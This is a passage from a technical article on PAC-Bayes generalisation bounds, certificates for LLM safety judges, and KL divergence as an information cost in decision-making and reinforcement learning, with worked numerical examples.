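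Learned priors brought large improvements. In 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues certified an error of at most 11% on MNIST, where the best published figure had been 46%. Wu and colleagues later compared several methods on the full set of ten digits, with 60,000 training images:

| Method | Error on test images | Certified limit on error |
|---|---|---|
| Prior fixed in advance | 33.5% | 45.7% |
| Split prior | 37.1% | 40.8% |
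| Split prior, comparison with a reference classifier | 15.1% | 19.2% |
| Recursive, two stages | 13.9% | 32.1% |
| Recursive, eight stages | 9.7% | 15.8% |

The third method also uses the first half of the data to train one reference classifier, and bounds how much worse the posterior is than that classifier. Its certified limit is lower than the two-stage recursive method's, although its test error is slightly higher. With eight stages, the recursive method does better on both. In that run, the divergence between successive stages fell from about 1,800 nats at the second stage to about 18 at the last. The table compares methods under similar training conditions and does not show the best certificates available, since the 11% from 2020 is lower than any in the table. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) has since applied the recursive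 method to reinforcement-learning agents.

### Bounds for language models

For language models, the successful approach has been to restrict what training can change and then compress the change. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify models that label another model's answers as safe or unsafe. They keep the base model fixed, train a small set of adjustments, round these to a few values and compress the result into a string of bits. The prior roughly halves a string's probability with each extra bit, so the divergence for a string of k bits is about k × 0.693 nats.

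Lamb and colleagues' smallest adaptation of a judge with eight billion parameters takes 80 bits, or about 63 nats once the code's length is included. LoRA, the standard method of fine-tuning with few trainable parameters, needed between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on BeaverTails, a benchmark with about 300,000 labelled examples. Even the shortest of these strings has a divergence of about 1.8 nats per example, and LoRA's certificates were vacuous in every test. Their most compact method, LoRA-GT, certified an error of at most 17% to 23% on the same benchmark, depending on the model. With this much data, the bound for an 80-bit string adds a margin of only about 0.01 to the error on the sample, so most of the certified error is the judges' sample error.

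The method also gave non-vacuous certificates on a benchmark with 792 examples, but a held-out test would have a smaller margin there. For an 80-bit string, the square-root form gives a margin of about 0.21, while applying Hoeffding's inequality to just 79 held-out examples gives 0.14. Lamb and colleagues prefer to keep scarce data for training, and note that a held-out test does not explain why some adaptations generalise better than others. Their certificates improved with shorter descriptions and depended much less on the size of the base model. These are good reasons to study the bounds, but an operator who only wants the tightest guarantee for one finished model should usually hold back some data.

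The certificates also depend on conditions that are easy to break. The base model must not have learned from the certification examples, which is hard to verify if they come from a public benchmark. A new certificate is needed if the model under supervision, its instructions or the kind of prompts it receives change. The labels are assumed to be correct, so any systematic error in them carries over to the certificate.

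*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends this line of work to training where an automatic checker supplies the reward.

### Deploying a single policy

Most PAC-Bayes guarantees cover the average over policies drawn from Q. For example, Dziugaite and Roy's certificates apply to a network that draws new random weights every time it classifies an image. The theorem does not cover the network at the centre of the distribution, although that network may well be better.

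Drawing one policy at random and keeping it loosens the bound only slightly. In the example with a distance of 10 and σ = 1, the quantity that replaces the divergence in the single-draw bound, ln(Q(π)/P(π)), has a mean of 50 nats and a standard deviation of 10. A draw at 60 nats would raise the limit on the gap only from about 0.17 to 0.18. However, the drawn policy is still a randomly disturbed version of the trained one, and the disturbance may lower its reward.

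Another option is to take a majority vote of the policies, weighted by Q. Suppose there are two actions, and exactly one of them earns a reward of 1 for each request. If the operator always takes the action that is more probable under Q, it is wrong only when policies with at least half of Q's probability choose the wrong action. The average reward's shortfall from 1 can therefore at most double, so a guarantee of 0.95 for the random policy becomes 0.90 for the fixed one.

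An operator who wants a bound for the trained policy itself has to concentrate Q around it. With continuous parameters, the divergence then grows without limit, and Dziugaite and colleagues report that most attempts at non-vacuous bounds for neural networks fail at this step. Rounding the parameters makes the number of possible policies finite, so Q can put all its probability on one of them. This lets Lamb and colleagues certify a single fixed judge. On BeaverTails, their compact judges had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of judges trained with LoRA. Most of this difference existed before rounding, because the compact method has so few parameters to adjust.

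### The Livni–Moran limitation

The standard bound gives no useful guarantee on some easy problems, whatever the prior. Suppose the standard reply is right for requests up to some unknown length, and passing the request to a technician is right for longer ones. The right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0. If the operator picks any cutoff that fits the examples, fewer than 50 examples are enough to guarantee, with 99% confidence, a true reward of at least 0.75, however many different lengths are possible.

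In *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, Livni and Moran (2020) proved that a standard PAC-Bayes bound cannot explain this success. For any learning algorithm, any sample size and any number N, however large, there is a distribution of requests with a perfect cutoff on which every prior fails. With probability at least 1/16, either the divergence exceeds N or the true reward is below 0.75, even if the prior was chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

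The proof is easiest to follow for an algorithm that uses only the order of the examples and their labels. To earn a high reward, it has to switch from one action to the other, and the switch happens at one of the examples. That example could have any of a huge number of lengths, and no prior can give a high probability to a switch at each of them. The divergence is therefore large for most lengths, and it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of possible lengths. For other algorithms, Livni and Moran use Ramsey theory, which finds regular patterns in any sufficiently large structure, to pick out a set of lengths on which the algorithm behaves almost as if it used only order and labels.

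In the theorem, the algorithm is fixed first, and then a distribution is chosen that is bad for it. But someone who knows the distribution first can put a uniform prior on a few well-spaced cutoffs and choose only among those, which keeps the divergence small.

The number of possible lengths may also have to be astronomically large, which Livni and Moran call perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. They prove that the sample size needed for a useful bound must grow with the number of lengths, but the growth they prove can be as slow as the iterated logarithm, the number of times one must take a logarithm to get down to 1. For 2^64 lengths, as many as a 64-bit number can represent, the iterated logarithm is 5. In practice, a cutoff stored in 64 bits has a divergence of at most 44 nats from a uniform prior, so 1,000 samples limit the gap to 0.16.

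According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), reviewers also objected that the paper analysed a bound far from the tightest and a problem of little practical interest. Livni and Moran replied that Seeger's bound can fail too, and that the result applies to any set of classifiers that includes these simple cutoffs.

A more constructive reply is to change what the prior may depend on. In *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021) pair each of the n real examples with an imagined second one. The prior may depend on all 2n examples, but not on which member of each pair is real. Among 2,000 known lengths, a cutoff can fall in only 2,001 distinct places, so a prior can cover them all. For a suitable algorithm, the divergence is at most about ln(2n), or 7.6 nats for n = 1,000, however many lengths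 are possible. The operator never has to collect the second sample, because the bound uses an average over it, and in cases like this one the operator can calculate a limit on that average from the real data.

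## In what sense is the KL term a cost of information?

Lamb and colleagues used the link between KL divergence and description length for their judges, but it holds for any prior and posterior. Many writers on decision-making therefore treat a policy's KL divergence from a reference policy as an information cost. The reference policy takes the place of the prior and gives the probability of each action before the agent considers the rewards.

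### Divergence as code length

Suppose one program chooses among four actions and reports each choice to another program in binary code. An efficient code has short words for common actions. Ideally, an action with probability P(a) takes log₂(1/P(a)) bits, so a code that suits four equally likely actions uses 2 bits for each. Now suppose the program actually takes the actions with probabilities 0.718, 0.264, 0.013 and 0.005. A code that suits these frequencies, and encodes many choices together, needs only 0.97 bits per choice. The code for equally likely actions wastes the other 1.03 bits, or 0.71 nats, and this waste is the KL divergence. Tishby and Polani (2011), in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, describe the divergence in this way, as the average difference in code length between assuming one distribution and knowing the actual one. In symbols,

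KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln(1/P)] − E_Q[ln(1/Q)].

If a code is designed for M equally likely actions but the program always takes the same one, the whole message length of ln M nats is wasted, because a code suited to the program's behaviour would need no message.

KL divergence also measures the length of a message that gives a receiver a draw from Q. Suppose the sender knows Q, the receiver knows only P, and both have the same long list of random draws from P. The sender can then give the receiver a draw from Q by naming a position in the list. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) gives a lower bound on the length of the shortest such message. This bound exceeds the KL divergence by at most log₂(KL + 1) + 1 bits. For a divergence of 50 nats, or 72 bits, the bound is between 72 and 80 bits. For the four actions, the excess could be as much as 2 bits, which is more than the divergence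 itself.

KL divergence measures the length of a message but not the computing needed to find it. Even a short message can take a lot of computing, because the sender has to search the list for a suitable draw. *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation* (2024) gives a method that needs about 2^((KL + 1.5)/ε) draws, where KL is in bits and ε is the permitted error in the receiver's distribution. With ε = 0.5, each extra bit of divergence multiplies the number of draws by four.

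### The Gibbs policy

An agent that pays for information maximises its expected reward minus KL/β. The inverse temperature, β, sets the exchange rate, so that one nat costs 1/β units of reward. The best policy follows from the identity behind the change-of-measure inequality. Setting h = βr in that identity and rearranging gives

E_Q[r] − KL(Q‖P)/β = (1/β) ln E_P[e^(βr)] − KL(Q‖G)/β,

where G, as before, gives each action a probability proportional to P(a)e^(βr(a)). Only the last term depends on Q, and it is zero when Q equals G. The Gibbs policy G is therefore the unique best choice, and its value is (1/β) ln E_P[e^(βr)]. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, call the objective a free energy, after a similar quantity in statistical physics.

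Suppose the four actions have rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 5. The Gibbs policy then has the probabilities used in the coding example.

| β | Expected reward | KL in nats | Reward minus KL/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.996 | 1.30 | 0.93 |
| no limit (greedy) | 1.00 | 1.39 | 1.00 |

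The last 0.07 of reward takes almost as much information as the first 0.43. At β = 5, the greedy choice would use 0.67 nats more than the Gibbs policy. The penalty for those extra nats is 0.13 in units of reward, which exceeds the 0.07 gain, so the objective would fall from 0.79 to 0.72. Choosing evenly between the two best actions uses 0.69 nats, nearly as much as the Gibbs policy, but gives a reward of only 0.90.

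β can also represent a fixed budget. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, start with an agent that may depart from its reference policy by at most K nats, and obtain the same family of policies. With a budget of 0.714 nats, no policy for the four actions earns more than 0.932. The same exponential formula appears when an opponent perturbs the rewards, though there it has a different meaning.

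Ortega and colleagues also interpret the information cost as the difficulty of a search. The agent draws actions from the reference policy until it accepts one. It accepts each with probability e^(β(r − r_max)), where r_max is the highest reward. The accepted action follows the Gibbs policy exactly. In the example, the agent needs 2.9 draws on average. The logarithm of this number is 1.05, which is the KL divergence of 0.71 plus β times the 0.07 of reward that the agent gives up.

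The number of draws depends on how common good options are, not on the total number of options. Ortega and colleagues simulated a million options, with rewards equal to the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. At β = 50, the formulas give about 100 draws and an expected reward of 0.98.

The logarithm comes from Ortega and colleagues' assumption that narrowing the options in two stages costs as much as narrowing them at once. The probabilities of success multiply across stages, so only a logarithm turns them into costs that add. This is a natural rule for measuring information but a poor one for measuring computing time. If every draw takes a second, doubling the number of draws doubles the time but raises the logarithmic cost by only about 0.69.

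### One reference policy for many states

An agent usually faces many states. Suppose state s occurs with probability p(s), and the agent has one reference policy ρ for all of them. Its average information cost is

Σ p(s) KL(π(·|s)‖ρ) = I(S;A) + KL(π̄‖ρ),

where π̄ gives the overall frequency of each action. The mutual information I(S;A) measures how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the action. The last term is zero when ρ equals π̄, so the best single reference policy is the agent's own average behaviour, as *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) explains. The information cost is then exactly the mutual information.

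At the help desk, the policy of replying to new requests and passing reopened ones to a technician leads to an average of 1.3 decisions per request, 77% of which concern new requests. The policy's KL divergence from a uniform reference policy is 0.69 nats per decision. The mutual information between state and action is only 0.54 nats, and the other 0.15 arises because the software replies more often than the uniform policy would. Software that always sent the standard reply would have the same KL divergence, but its mutual information would be zero because its action would not depend on the state.

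Maximising reward minus I(S;A)/β is the central problem of rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression. The theory gives the minimum number of bits per symbol needed to describe a source with a given average error. Here the states are the source, the actions are the description, and a low reward counts as a large error. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) plots the highest reward any policy can achieve with each amount of information. The standard method of finding this curve, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, computes the Gibbs policy for each state, resets the reference policy to the average of these policies, and repeats.

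*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) illustrates the effect with three states and three actions. One action is right in two of the states, another is right in the remaining state, and the third is never right. Suppose the states are equally common and a right action earns 1. A perfect policy has a mutual information of 0.64 nats. Always taking the common action, the one that is right in two states, earns 0.67 with no mutual information. With β = 2, the best policy earns 0.88 at 0.27 nats. It errs 5% of the time in the two states where the common action is right and 26% of the time in the third, where it errs only by taking the common action. A uniform reference policy with the same β leads to a reward of 0.79 at 0.43 nats.

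For any β up to ln 2 (about 0.69), the best policy in this example ignores the state. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) calls this behaviour abstraction, in which the agent treats different observations alike because telling them apart is not worth the information processing it requires.

### Information over many steps

An agent that acts repeatedly pays for information at every step, and an action can lead to states where good decisions are expensive. Grau-Moya and colleagues subtract (1/β) ln(π(a|s)/ρ(a|s)) from each reward. When the agent knows how its actions affect the state and does not discount later rewards, the best value F(s) of a state satisfies

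F(s) = (1/β) ln E_ρ[exp(β E[r + F(s′)])],

where s′ is the next state and E_ρ averages over actions drawn from the reference policy. This is a version of the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. The usual version takes the maximum over actions, whereas this one takes the exponential average from the single-step case.

In the help desk example, suppose that a standard reply to a reopened request earns no reward and ends the case. Let β be 5 and the reference policy uniform. For a reopened request, the software calls a technician with probability 0.95, and F is 0.47. For a new request, a standard reply is therefore worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.47 = 0.84, and calling a technician is worth 0.6. The software sends the standard reply with probability 0.77, and F for the new request is 0.755. The software's expected reward is 0.81, compared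 with 0.88 for the best policy without information costs.

Tishby and Polani count information differently. Their information-to-go measures how far the whole future sequence of states and actions departs from a prior in which every step is independent. The prior gives all states equal probability, and its action probabilities π̂ are the policy's average over those states. If J(s,a) is the information-to-go after action a in state s, then

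J(s,a) = E[ln(p(s′|s,a)/p̂(s′)) + ln(π(a′|s′)/π̂(a′)) + J(s′,a′)],

where p(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′, p̂ is the prior over states, and a′ is the next action. The first logarithm measures the environment's response to the agent, and only the second measures the agent's own decision.

Their free energy is L(s,a) = J(s,a) − β × (expected future reward), which the agent minimises. Dividing it by −β gives the familiar reward minus information/β. It has its own recursion,

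L(s,a) = E[ln(p(s′|s,a)/p̂(s′)) − βr + ln(π(a′|s′)/π̂(a′)) + L(s′,a′)],

and the best policy satisfies

π(a|s) = π̂(a)e^(−L(s,a))/Z(s), with π̂(a) = Σ p̂(s)π(a|s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy depends on L and π̂, which in turn depend on the policy. Tishby and Polani therefore update all three in turn until they stop changing, which combines the Bellman equation with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. In their computations this process settled on one policy for every finite β, but they did not prove that it always does.

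Tishby and Polani tested the method in a small maze. The agent starts in the lower left corner and loses 1 for every step until it reaches a target in the upper right. With a small β, it wanders almost at random and reaches the target by a very long route. As β rises, its choices become less random and the route shortens. When β grows without limit, the agent takes a shortest route, and if several policies give equally short routes, the method selects the one with the least information-to-go. The curve of reward against information has the same meaning as in rate-distortion theory, except that the information includes the environment's part. They left it to later work to calculate the agent's part separately.

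### Which distributions does the divergence compare?

Papers on learned policies use KL divergence for at least three comparisons, and a small value for one does not imply a small value for the others. The simplest is between two action distributions in one state. For the help desk software with β = 5, this divergence is 0.154 nats for a new request and 0.502 nats for a reopened one.

KL divergence can also compare the distributions of whole trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions. When two policies act in the same environment, the probabilities of moving between states cancel in the ratio of trajectory probabilities. This leaves the sum of the action divergences, weighted by how often the agent visits each state. The software reopens a request with probability 0.77 × 0.3 = 0.231, so the trajectory divergence is 0.154 + 0.231 × 0.502 = 0.27 nats. Over 1,000 steps, a divergence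 of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 10 nats. Information-to-go is larger because its prior does not share the environment's transitions, so they do not cancel.

In the bounds for neural networks, the KL term compares distributions over parameters, or more generally over entire policies. Confusing it with the divergence between distributions over actions can produce a false guarantee. Suppose there are so many kinds of request that no two of the operator's 1,000 samples are of the same kind. For each kind, a coin toss decided which of two actions is right. The operator's posterior is uniform over all policies that take the right action in every sampled case. Its estimated reward is 1, but on new requests it is right only half the time.

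In any state, the action divergence from a uniform reference policy is at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The mutual information between states and actions is close to zero, since almost every new request gets a random action. If the operator put 0.69 into McAllester's square-root form, the bound would limit the gap to 0.06, although the true gap is 0.5. The bound requires the divergence over policies, which is 1,000 × ln 2 = 693 nats and gives a limit of 0.59. Low action information therefore does not by itself show that a policy is robust to noisy rewards. Any such claim needs a bound that contains action information.

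The KL term can also overstate the information that affects the agent's actions, which makes the bound looser but not invalid. If the agent draws its parameters from Q or P and then acts, the divergence between the resulting action distributions can't exceed KL(Q‖P). It can be much smaller, because exchanging two hidden units in a neural network changes the parameters without changing what the network does. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) therefore derives bounds based on the information in the network's predictions instead of its weights.

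### The information a policy contains about its data

Mutual information also appears in a bound on the average gap between estimated and true reward. Let D be the data and W the policy that the learning algorithm selects. For rewards between 0 and 1, Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, prove that the average gap over repeated data sets is at most

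√(I(D;W)/(2n)).

I(D;W) measures how much the chosen policy reveals about the data, whereas I(S;A) measures how much an action reveals about the state. By the same identity as before, the average of KL(Q‖P) over data sets is I(D;W) plus the divergence of the average posterior from P. The bound thus corresponds to a PAC-Bayes bound with the best possible fixed prior. For the ten equally good wordings, that prior is uniform, and the limit is again 0.21.

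The bound needs no prior, but an operator can't calculate I(D;W) without knowing the distribution of the data. The bound is also less informative about any particular data set. Xu and Raginsky give a version that holds with probability 1 − δ, in which the information appears as I(D;W)/δ. With 5 nats, 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, it limits the gap only to 0.46, because an average of 5 nats could mean 100 nats on one data set in twenty and none on the rest. If the operator has measured a divergence of 5 nats for the data set at hand, McAllester's form limits the average gap under Q to 0.078.

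Another difficulty is that I(D;W) can be infinite when a deterministic algorithm has a continuous output, as TU Berlin's *PAC-Bayes and Mutual Information Bounds for Generalization* warns. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) instead uses the information between the output and each sample. If an algorithm outputs the average of 1,000 normally distributed measurements, the output contains infinite information about the whole dataset but only 0.0005 nats about any one measurement.

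Xu and Raginsky also show how the Gibbs formula arises in learning. Ideally, an algorithm would maximise estimated reward minus I(D;W)/β, but it can't compute the penalty. Replacing I(D;W) with the average divergence from a fixed prior makes the problem solvable, and the solution is the Gibbs posterior. For rewards between 0 and 1, its estimated reward exceeds its true reward by at most β/(2n) on average, which is 0.05 for β = 100 and n = 1,000 samples. β limits how strongly the posterior can react to the data. The posterior's average true reward falls short of the best policy's by at most ln(1/P(best))/β + β/(2n). With ten policies, a uniform prior and 1,000 samples, this shortfall is at most 0.07 when β = 68.

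### When is the cost literal?

The cost is literal when the information must pass through a channel of limited capacity. Suppose one program reads requests and another acts on them, and the line between them can carry at most 0.4 bits per request. In the example with three states, the policy that earns 0.88 needs 0.27 nats, or 0.39 bits, so the line can carry enough information for it, but not for the perfect policy, which needs 0.92 bits. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* uses Shannon's theory of communication to justify this kind of limit on human decisions.

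Even here, the programs reach the theoretical rate only by encoding many requests together, which delays the actions. Tishby and Polani acknowledge that coding theorems apply to very long sequences, while an agent's run may be short. They suggest imagining endless restarts, or many decision processes that share capacity, but leave the proof to future work. For a single quick decision, the mutual information is only a lower limit on the message's length, and the actual message may be much longer.

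Human memory provides some evidence for a real capacity limit. Lai and Gershman had 200 people learn which of three keys to press for each of several pictures. As their model predicts, people favoured keys that were right for several pictures, and did so more when they had more to remember. Under time pressure, their choices depended less on the picture. Standard models of reinforcement learning and working memory, which have no penalty for complex policies, did not fit these results. The results do not identify the channel that has this limit, and *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* notes that how the brain compresses policies remains unknown.

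Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, point out that a penalty on KL divergence does not directly address the rate at which information passes from the environment to the agent. Real sensors, processors and memories limit that rate. Tiomkin and Tishby instead compare the probability of an action given the current state with its probability given only the previous state and action. If the environment has no randomness, an agent that remembers its last state and action already knows its current state. By this measure, the agent needs no new information, even if its policy is far from a fixed reference.

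Physical arguments for the KL cost also depend on their assumptions. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives the free energy from axioms and compares a decision-maker to a machine that changes its physical state as it computes. The axioms determine the form of the cost for any machine that satisfies them, but whether a particular computer's energy use or running time follows that form has to be measured.

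In other work the penalty is mainly a mathematical convenience. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe a method by Todorov in which the agent directly controls the probabilities of moving between states and is penalized by the KL divergence from the uncontrolled probabilities. With this penalty, the Bellman equation becomes a much easier problem in linear algebra. The method does not require anyone to transmit or store the corresponding number of bits. Tishby and Polani reject this view of their own penalty and insist that it represents a processing cost. That is reasonable for an organism or a robot with limited bandwidth, but the equations are the same without that limit, so evidence for a literal cost has to come from the agent's hardware or behaviour.

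The KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound needs no such evidence, because the proof holds whether or not the operator ever sends a message.

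## Are policies that use little information robust to noisy rewards?

A PAC-Bayes bound is the estimated reward minus a penalty for KL divergence, and an agent with an information cost maximises an expression of nearly the same form. From about 2010, Naftali Tishby and several colleagues argued that, because of this similarity, using less information also protects an agent against errors in its rewards.

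Tishby and Polani argued informally that the policy with the lowest free energy is the least committed, because it constrains the future least, and is therefore the most robust. For a more precise result, they pointed to a paper in preparation by Jonathan Rubin, Ohad Shamir and Tishby, who published their analysis in the chapter *Trading Value and Information in MDPs* (2012).

Rubin, Shamir and Tishby leave out the environment's part of information-to-go and concentrate on control information, the part that goes into selecting actions. For a policy π and a reference policy ρ, one can write it as

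I(π) = E_π[Σ ln(π(a|s)/ρ(a|s))],

where the sum runs over the steps of one episode. Their algorithm, INFO-RL, trades control information against expected return, the total reward of an episode. With a fixed reference policy, the calculation is the one that gave the help desk software its soft policy. It starts with any value for each state, replaces that value with an exponential average over actions, and repeats until the values settle. Tishby, in *Ambiguity aversion and the role of information in decision making and planning*, reports that the optimisation problem has a unique minimum and that the computation converges, although the problem is not convex. Tishby and Polani had left convergence unproved for their own version.

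The robustness claim appears most plainly in the description of a talk, Tishby's *Future Information Minimization as PAC Bayes regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), which says that a PAC-Bayes bound shows the soft policies to be "robust to uncertainties in the reward values". The same KL term thus both penalizes information and guards against overfitting. *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2011) more cautiously described the link as a conjecture by Tishby and Polani. The 2012 chapter follows its PAC-Bayesian analysis with an example called the "Mine Field". Another talk, *How to discount Information* (2012), likewise presents a robustness theorem and then a similar example.

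### A case in which the claim holds

The following derivation is a reconstruction, not the chapter's own proof, and the example is invented. A robot crosses a field in ten steps, choosing one of four lanes at each step. Every cell has a reward between 0 and 0.1, lower where the ground is more dangerous, so the return of a crossing lies between 0 and 1. The operator knows exactly how the robot moves but doesn't know the rewards. They have n independent surveys of the field, each giving a noisy but unbiased estimate of every cell's reward.

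We can treat each trajectory as one of the candidates in a PAC-Bayes bound. Each survey assigns every trajectory a return, which is the sum of the figures along it, and the average over the n surveys is an unbiased estimate of that trajectory's true return. A policy π defines a distribution over trajectories, which we take as the posterior Q, and the reference policy defines the prior P. Both policies act under the same dynamics, so KL(Q‖P) is again the expected sum of the action divergences, which is I(π).

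Let V(π) be the true expected return and V̂(π) the return that a planner would calculate from the averaged surveys. McAllester's square-root form then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies

V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − √((I(π) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

The robot draws a trajectory from Q simply by crossing the field, so the guarantee applies to the policy as it would actually run.

The robot's operator can use the action divergence in a bound because every survey covers every cell and therefore tests every trajectory. The operator in the previous section who memorised 1,000 requests could not, because each request tested only one case.

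Suppose n = 200 surveys, δ = 0.05 and the reference policy is uniform. A policy that always follows one path has a KL divergence of 10 × ln 4 = 13.9 nats from the reference, and its estimated return can exceed its true return by at most √((13.9 + 6.3)/400) = 0.225. For a soft policy with a divergence of 4 nats, the limit is 0.161. The soft policy therefore has the better guarantee only if its estimated return is less than 0.064 below that of the fixed-path policy. This margin shrinks quickly as the number of surveys grows.

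| Surveys | Limit on gap, fixed path | Limit on gap, soft policy (4 nats) | Largest worthwhile sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.442 | 0.311 | 0.131 |
| 200 | 0.225 | 0.161 | 0.064 |
| 2,000 | 0.073 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| 20,000 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.006 |

These figures slightly overstate the soft policy's advantage. For a single path, a union bound over the 4¹⁰ possible paths is tighter than McAllester's form and limits the gap to 0.205 with 200 surveys. The permitted sacrifice then falls to about 0.045, or 0.043 if the operator splits δ between the two bounds to choose freely between them.

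The linear form of the bound explains the double use of the KL term. For a λ fixed in advance, maximising the guarantee means maximising V̂(π) − I(π)/λ, so λ acts as the inverse temperature β. This gives β a meaning unrelated to the agent's processing limits. For a given I(π), the best λ grows as the square root of the number of surveys. When I(π) is 4 nats, the best λ is 106 with 200 surveys and 1,058 with 20,000. An operator who wants only protection from noise should therefore penalise information less as data accumulate, whereas a robot with a narrow communication channel would have to keep the penalty.

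### Reward values, MDP parameters and variation between runs

Tishby's talks, the 2012 chapter and the work of Tishby and Polani each name a different thing that the policy is supposed to be robust to. The derivation supports the claim in the talks, which is about errors in reward values, as long as those errors are noise. If all 200 surveys overlook the same mine, each gives an estimate for that cell that is wrong by the same amount, and a policy that uses 4 nats of information has no special protection from that error. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also separates these two kinds of error, for language models trained on human feedback. In its theorem, the KL divergence between posterior and prior appears only in the sampling error, while the error from a shifted reward has a separate term.

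The abstract of the 2012 chapter refers more broadly to partial knowledge of the MDP's parameters. These include both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states, but the derivation assumes the probabilities are known. At the help desk, suppose the operator believes that a standard reply settles 70% of new requests when it really settles 50%. The operator would then expect a uniform policy, which has no information cost, to earn 0.695 when it really earns 0.625, and extra reward tables would not correct the error.

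Grau-Moya and colleagues add a second KL term to handle uncertain transitions. It measures how far the agent's working beliefs about the environment depart from its Bayesian beliefs, and its inverse temperature is separate from the one for actions. A negative value shifts the working beliefs towards environments in which the agent does badly, so the agent plans cautiously. Changing the inverse temperature for actions does not by itself produce this caution.

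The derivation can be extended to unknown transitions, but the bound becomes looser. Suppose each datum were a complete simulated world that fixed in advance what every action would lead to in every state. Each candidate would then have to be a plan that specifies an action for every state, because the same plan would produce different trajectories in different worlds. In the field, a plan has to cover 37 states: the starting point and four possible positions before each of the other nine steps. A fixed plan would require 51 nats instead of 13.9, and the limit on the gap would rise from 0.225 to 0.38. The 51 nats include choices for positions that the robot almost never reaches, so this quantity is no longer the control information. In *PAC-Bayesian Model Selection for Reinforcement Learning*, Fard and Pineau (2010) used a different approach to derive the first PAC-Bayes bounds for learning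 from a fixed batch of experience. Their priors can describe either the environment's dynamics or the values of actions. In their experiments, the method used informative priors and ignored misleading ones.

Tishby and Polani write that policies with the smallest KL terms have the tightest bound on how much the accumulated reward varies between episodes, citing the paper then in preparation. On its natural reading, this claim does not follow from the derivation. The derivation bounds the difference between an estimated average and the true average, but not how far individual episodes scatter around the true average.

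With a small change to the field, the policy that uses less information has the more variable reward. Suppose one lane always gives a reward of 0.1 per step and the others always give nothing. A robot that keeps to the good lane earns exactly 1 on every crossing and uses 13.9 nats of information. The uniform policy uses no information, but it earns 0.25 on average with a standard deviation of 0.14. Tishby and Polani observe that an agent with a soft policy follows trajectories that branch out more and more over time.

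Their information-to-go can even favour unpredictable outcomes. Its environmental part is the divergence of the next state's distribution from a uniform one, which is zero when the next state is completely random. Other things being equal, an agent that minimises it therefore prefers actions with scattered results. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) uses a different objective, which rewards the agent for visiting states that its model predicts accurately. In one illustration, a driver that uses few bits keeps a larger distance from the car ahead, because tailgating requires close attention and fast reactions. Such a policy may well behave more consistently because it avoids situations that need information, but it would avoid them even if the reward were perfectly known.

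A more charitable reading is that each episode has its own noisy rewards and the bound concerns the agent's average return over a set of episodes. The derivation covers this case, but the bound is informative only if the set is large enough. With one episode and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives even the reference policy a margin of 1.22, which is vacuous for returns between 0 and 1.

### A better guarantee is not always a smaller error

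Penalizing the information a policy uses lowers an upper bound on the gap between its estimated and true return. Two policies may both have gaps far below their bounds, and the one with the better guarantee may have the lower true return.

Suppose first that the lanes are all equally good, and that each survey gives every cell a figure of 0 or 0.1 with equal probability. After 200 surveys, the standard error for a cell is 0.0035. The estimate for the best-looking of four lanes is on average about 1.03 standard errors too high, so over ten steps the path through the best-looking cells looks 0.036 better than it is, compared with the limit of 0.225. A policy that takes the best-looking lane with probability 0.676 and each other lane with probability 0.108 uses 4 nats of information, and its average overestimate is 0.021. The soft policy is less exposed to noise here, and by a larger proportion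 than the limits suggest.

Now suppose that the average reward per cell is 0.062 in one lane and 0.05 in the others. The surveys identify the better lane at about 98% of steps, so the chosen path's estimated return is only about 0.003 above its true return. With typical surveys, the path has an estimated return of 0.62 and a guarantee of 0.395, or 0.415 with the union bound. The soft policy has an estimated return of 0.581 and a guarantee of 0.420. An operator who chose the policy with the highest guarantee would adopt the soft policy and lose almost 0.04 of true return.

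The best defence of the operator's choice is that they do not know how far apart the lanes are. A guarantee has to cover unlucky surveys as well as typical ones, and someone who must avoid a return below 0.4 may reasonably accept a lower typical return for that protection. Part of the problem is also that this bound is loose, because it allows for the worst case, in which the errors in all ten cells of a path move together. If the errors in different cells are independent, Hoeffding's lemma applies to each cell separately, and the margins of the linear form shrink by a factor of √10. With two values of λ fixed in advance, one suited to each policy, the limit is 0.066 for the path and 0.044 for the soft policy. The path then has the better guarantee, at 0.554 against 0.537, so a penalty tuned to the looser bound would make the policy softer than the noise warrants.

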